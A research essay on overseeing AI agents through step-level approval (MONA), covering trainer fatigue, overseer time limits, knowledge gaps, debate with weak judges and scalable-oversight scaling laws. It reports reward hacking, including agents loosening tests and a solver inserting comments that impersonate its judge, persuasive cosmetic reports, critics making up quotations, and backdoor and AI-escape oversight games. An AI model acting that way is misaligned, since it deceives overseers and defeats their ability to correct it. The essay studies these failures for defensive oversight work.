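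MONA's coding experiment illustrates why large steps are a problem. If the researchers had combined the tests and the program into one step with one rating, the model would have earned more reward for writing trivial tests, just as it did in ordinary training. A block of 30 tool calls with a single rating has the same weakness. The agent could loosen a test in the fifth call and benefit from it in the twenty-fifth, even with γ set to 0. Coarser steps therefore effectively lengthen the optimization horizon, as M-step myopia does explicitly.

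Small steps are easier to check, but the value of each one is hard to estimate. Suppose the 960 actions together raise the chance of success from 0 to 0.96, so each adds 0.001 on average, and the overseer's estimates of this chance are typically off by 0.05. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so she would need 2,500 independent ratings of similar actions to bring the error down to 0.001. A block of 30 actions adds 0.03, and three ratings would bring the error below that.

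Real actions aren't this uniform. A few matter a great deal, and the overseer can simply see that many others are sensible. But if she rates only whether each command is sensible, her ratings reflect little foresight, and a one-step agent may fail to finish the task, as in the noisy version of Camera Dropbox.

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that cutting work into several steps also makes it harder to evaluate than leaving it as one step, because the agent can react to what happens between steps. They add that a very long single step is very hard to evaluate too.

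A developer could try to separate the two kinds of judgement. The agent would submit a plan for the next half hour, the overseer would rate the plan's long-term value, and a cheaper reviewer would check whether each action followed it. The 960-action task would then need 32 difficult judgements. MONA's experiments did not test this arrangement. The overseer would still approve a persuasive plan with a hidden fault, and an agent could follow an approved plan exactly and still do harm in a way the plan didn't rule out.

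### Trainers who go quiet

Even in short sessions, people don't keep rating at a steady pace. In a maze experiment with sessions of at most four minutes, Knox and Stone excluded three trainers for giving too little feedback. Two gave none, and the third responded to about one step in a hundred. Every trainer they kept responded to more than one in ten.

Trainers who start well also tend to give less feedback as learning goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found this decline, including the work on Cobot, where it caused trouble for the designers. Trainers may get tired, or they may see no need to keep praising what the agent now does reliably.

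If trainers stop giving feedback because they are satisfied rather than tired, they should start again when the agent slips. The trainers in the Minecraft patrol task did, which fits satisfaction better, although they had also written the paper and so had good reason to stay alert. The virtual-dog experiment supports satisfaction less directly, because it asked people to rate every move and so could not show how often they would have chosen to respond. Neither result rules out fatigue in longer sessions. Trainers may also stop because they no longer expect the agent to improve, as most of those who taught Tetris did.

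MacGlashan and colleagues consider tapering a useful habit. It saves the trainer effort and removes the need to separate training from ordinary use, because she can let the agent work and step in only when something goes wrong. Tapering suits algorithms such as COACH, which leave the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

Missing ratings are easy to mishandle when training language-model agents. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and average 0.7, and the training program records a missing rating as 0, every action the overseer skips looks like a serious mistake. The program has to leave skipped actions out of training or prompt the overseer to rate them.

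Even then, if she skips actions because they look fine to her, a learned rater would train mostly on actions that caught her attention, many of them bad, and on few examples of ordinary good work. Choosing the actions at random avoids this, but then she also has to rate dull ones, which are likely to tire her. Fatigue could do particular damage if she reads each episode in order, because she would be least careful when rating the last steps, where a hack often produces its reward.

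### What an overseer can manage in 2026

OpenAI's figures indicate how thinly people already spread their attention. By October, its agents did 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher each day. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

If a researcher spent her whole working day overseeing her agents' 45.6 hours of work, she would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour. At one action a minute, her agents would take about 2,700 actions a day. If each review took ten minutes, she could review 48 of them, or fewer than 2%. That is more than the 1% in the table, but it would take all her time. These figures are for agents at work, and training involves far more attempts.

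Automatic raters can cover every turn. Methods such as *TRACE* and *TreeHCA* assign credit within long attempts, but they base it mainly on the outcome, so they do not satisfy MONA's condition. The judge in the video-editing experiment came closer in form, but training on its ratings made the agent's results worse. Step-level training of long-running agents is therefore feasible, but there is still no comparable demonstration of far-sighted approval over dozens of turns from a rater that does not rely on the outcome.

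Recent tests of judgement suggest why such a rater is hard to build. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two tasks in METR's update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI's agents were similarly uneven, succeeding in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 29% of those to build environments for training and evaluating models.

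A model that can watch for known faults in a training run could take over much of the routine checking. Rating the long-term value of unfinished research is closer to the tasks on which models did poorly, so a developer who wants far-sighted ratings would have to reserve much of the overseer's limited time for them.

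## Overseers who know less than the agent

An overseer with unlimited time could still rate an action wrongly if the agent knows more about it than she does. In the early experiments, trainers rarely knew less than the agent. The maze trainers could see the whole maze and had already steered the robot to the goal, and many of the mountain car trainers had driven the car first. These trainers usually knew a good next action and only had to compare the agent's choice with it. Even in Bowling, where most of the Deep TAMER agents beat their trainers, the trainers could see how many pins fell.

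### Three gaps

Approval training has a different effect in each of three cases. The overseer may be unable to do a task herself but still recognise good work. She may be unable to tell how much an action will be worth later. Or the agent may be able to convince her that a bad action is good.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a slow database, and the agent compares three actions. The table gives made-up values for the actions and the ratings that three different overseers would give them:

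| Action | True value | Overseer who can judge it | Overseer who cannot foresee its value | Overseer whom the agent can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fix | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar redesign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cosmetic change with a persuasive report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With γ = 0, the agent learns to take the action with the highest rating. If the overseer can judge the redesign, she gets it even if she could never have come up with it herself, so the agent does better than she would have done alone. If she can't foresee its value, she gets the standard fix and loses 0.3. If the agent can mislead her, she gets the cosmetic change.

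Farquhar and colleagues expect people to be able to judge much that they could not do themselves, because evaluating a plan is easier than devising it and carrying it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some evidence for this from language models. The stronger models solved 60 to 74% of the programming and logic problems they were given, but were right 76 to 91% of the time when they judged whether an answer was correct. This comparison somewhat overstates how much easier judging is, since random guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time but almost never produces a working program.

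The overseer who can't foresee the redesign's value makes an honest mistake. More training will not correct it, because the agent learns from her rating of 0.3 and never receives the 0.9. She could correct it by trying the redesign and learning from the result, but then her ratings would start to depend on outcomes.

An agent can learn to persuade without intending to deceive. If some of its reports happen to be more reassuring and earn higher ratings, training makes reassuring reports more common. As with flattery, a one-step objective doesn't prevent this.

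The overseer may also not know which gap she is facing, because the redesign and the cosmetic change could both look to her like unfamiliar proposals with confident explanations.

### Restricting the agent to plans the overseer can follow

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. *Scalable oversight* methods, which help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, are meant to widen the spotlight, while MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it.

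The argument for MONA depends on what happens to a plan that the overseer doesn't understand. In ordinary training, the plan keeps its full reward unless someone recognises that it is bad, so the overseer has to recognise every bad plan the optimizer might find. Under MONA, the plan's opening steps get little reward unless they produce immediate results or the overseer finds them promising. Ordinary training can therefore teach the agent a harmful plan that the overseer doesn't understand, whereas MONA may keep it from learning a good one.

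This works only if the overseer withholds approval from what she doesn't understand. If she wrongly thinks she understands a plan, she will approve its first step, and MONA will then train the agent to take that step.

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder at first. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised people.

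Giving up such moves isn't worth it in Go, where a bad move can lose at most one game. Elsewhere, it depends on the size of the possible losses. Suppose the database overseer can't tell good unfamiliar proposals, worth 0.9, from useless ones, worth 0.1. Approving all of them beats the standard fix only if more than 62.5% are good. If the bad ones could instead destroy the company's records, and were worth −10, more than 97% would have to be good. She also can't assume that the percentage of good proposals will stay the same. If she approves whatever she doesn't understand, training doesn't favour the good proposals, and useless ones may be easier to produce.

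### How much more capable must the overseer be?

One claim about approval-directed agents is that the overseer needs to be only slightly more capable than the agent. Someone who gives an agent a long-term goal has to get the goal right in advance, including what it implies in situations she has never imagined. An overseer who rates actions can instead correct the agent when it makes a mistake or takes a rule of thumb too far. People could therefore start with a weak agent and bootstrap, as Christiano proposed.

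This assumes that the agent has no relevant information that its overseer lacks. For example, an agent might read 2,000 emails and then propose paying an invoice, while the overseer sees only the invoice and a short explanation. If one of the emails warned that the supplier's bank details were fraudulent, the agent could know that the payment is a mistake while a more intelligent overseer approves it. Her intelligence might make her more suspicious, but she still wouldn't know what the email said.

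She could ask for the emails, but she has limited time to read them all. Knowledge the agent absorbed in training is harder to share, because there may be no document to show her.

"Slightly more capable" is also difficult to measure. The overseer has to judge actions better than the whole process that proposes them, and how capable that process is depends partly on how many actions it tries.

For agents more capable than any person, the overseer would have to be a group of people, a model, or people working with models. Researchers have mostly tested the related question of whether a weaker judge can tell good answers from bad ones when a stronger model supplies both the answers and the criticism.

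### When the judge is weaker

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and others, 2024) showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied how this develops when the judge is a weaker model.

Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. It read each solution, and training rewarded the solver when the judge marked the final answer correct. The researchers used the true answers only to measure what was happening.

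The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. It learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Each solution was a single action with a single rating, so this was single-step reward hacking.

In the *debate* version, the same model also played a critic, who argued that the solution was wrong and earned more the more often the judge agreed. The judge then stayed about as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the solver kept most of its accuracy as training continued:

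| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training. The solvers were also only slightly better at the problems than their judges, with a gap of about eight percentage points even for the best solver trained with a critic.

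The critic could also mislead the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge.

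Kenton and colleagues also found that being able to classify solutions accurately was not enough for the critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify accurately when trained to do so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models without training them. The stronger model proposed an answer and a critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the stronger model only defends its own answer. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers:

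| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved by stronger model alone | Solved by judge alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
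| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

(The gain in the last row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.)

The critic helped most in the two pairs with the largest gaps, but it also helped in one of the two pairs with the smallest, so the size of the gap does not explain where it helped. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Where the critic helped, the first round of critique provided almost all the benefit.

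### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. In the basic version, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

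Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After consultancy, in which one copy argued for an assigned answer and took questions, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started below 50%, so its members would have improved just by guessing, and more than two in five of their judgments were still wrong after the debate. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

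Debate did not reliably help the models that served as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a difference that was not quite significant.

An overseer who asks an agent to explain its own action is in much the same position as a judge advised by a consultant, so the consultancy result matters for approval. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

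### Larger gaps

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and agent grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A gap of 400 points means the stronger side should win about ten games for every one it loses.

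Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers a gap of 400 points in general ability. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a war game about an AI trying to escape. The chances were lower still for stronger systems. Even the debate figure is not reassuring, because a judge who guessed between two sides in a single debate would be right half the time. These percentages come from curves fitted to the games, and the researchers did not test a complete chain of overseers.

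The games also differed in which side benefited from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the backdoor game, attackers improved faster than overseers, mainly because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

### Judging single steps

In the experiments by Kenton, Elasky, Carro and their colleagues, the judges assessed finished answers or claims. Engels and colleagues scored whole games. But an overseer in MONA has to rate one action in the middle of a task.

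Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, came closer to this by testing models on single steps of mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and human experts marked all 1,860 steps. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake. The marking took more than 500 hours, or over 16 minutes a step including reviews, even though the experts could consult official solutions.

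The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. The scores below average a model's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing would score about 50%:

| Model marking the steps | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| Best specialised step model | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% |

The weaker models accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. Training on such ratings would reward most mistakes. But the small open model gpt-oss-20B did better than Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models it was grading, so a judge does not always have to be more capable overall than the model it judges.

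Instructions can also make a large difference to how well a weaker model judges work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones at judging whole proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

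In *Hard2Verify*, experts marked whether each step was correct and properly justified, but a correct step may not help solve the problem. A model with a perfect score might therefore still be unable to give far-sighted approval. None of these experiments tested whether debate or criticism helps a weaker overseer predict how useful unfinished work will turn out to be.
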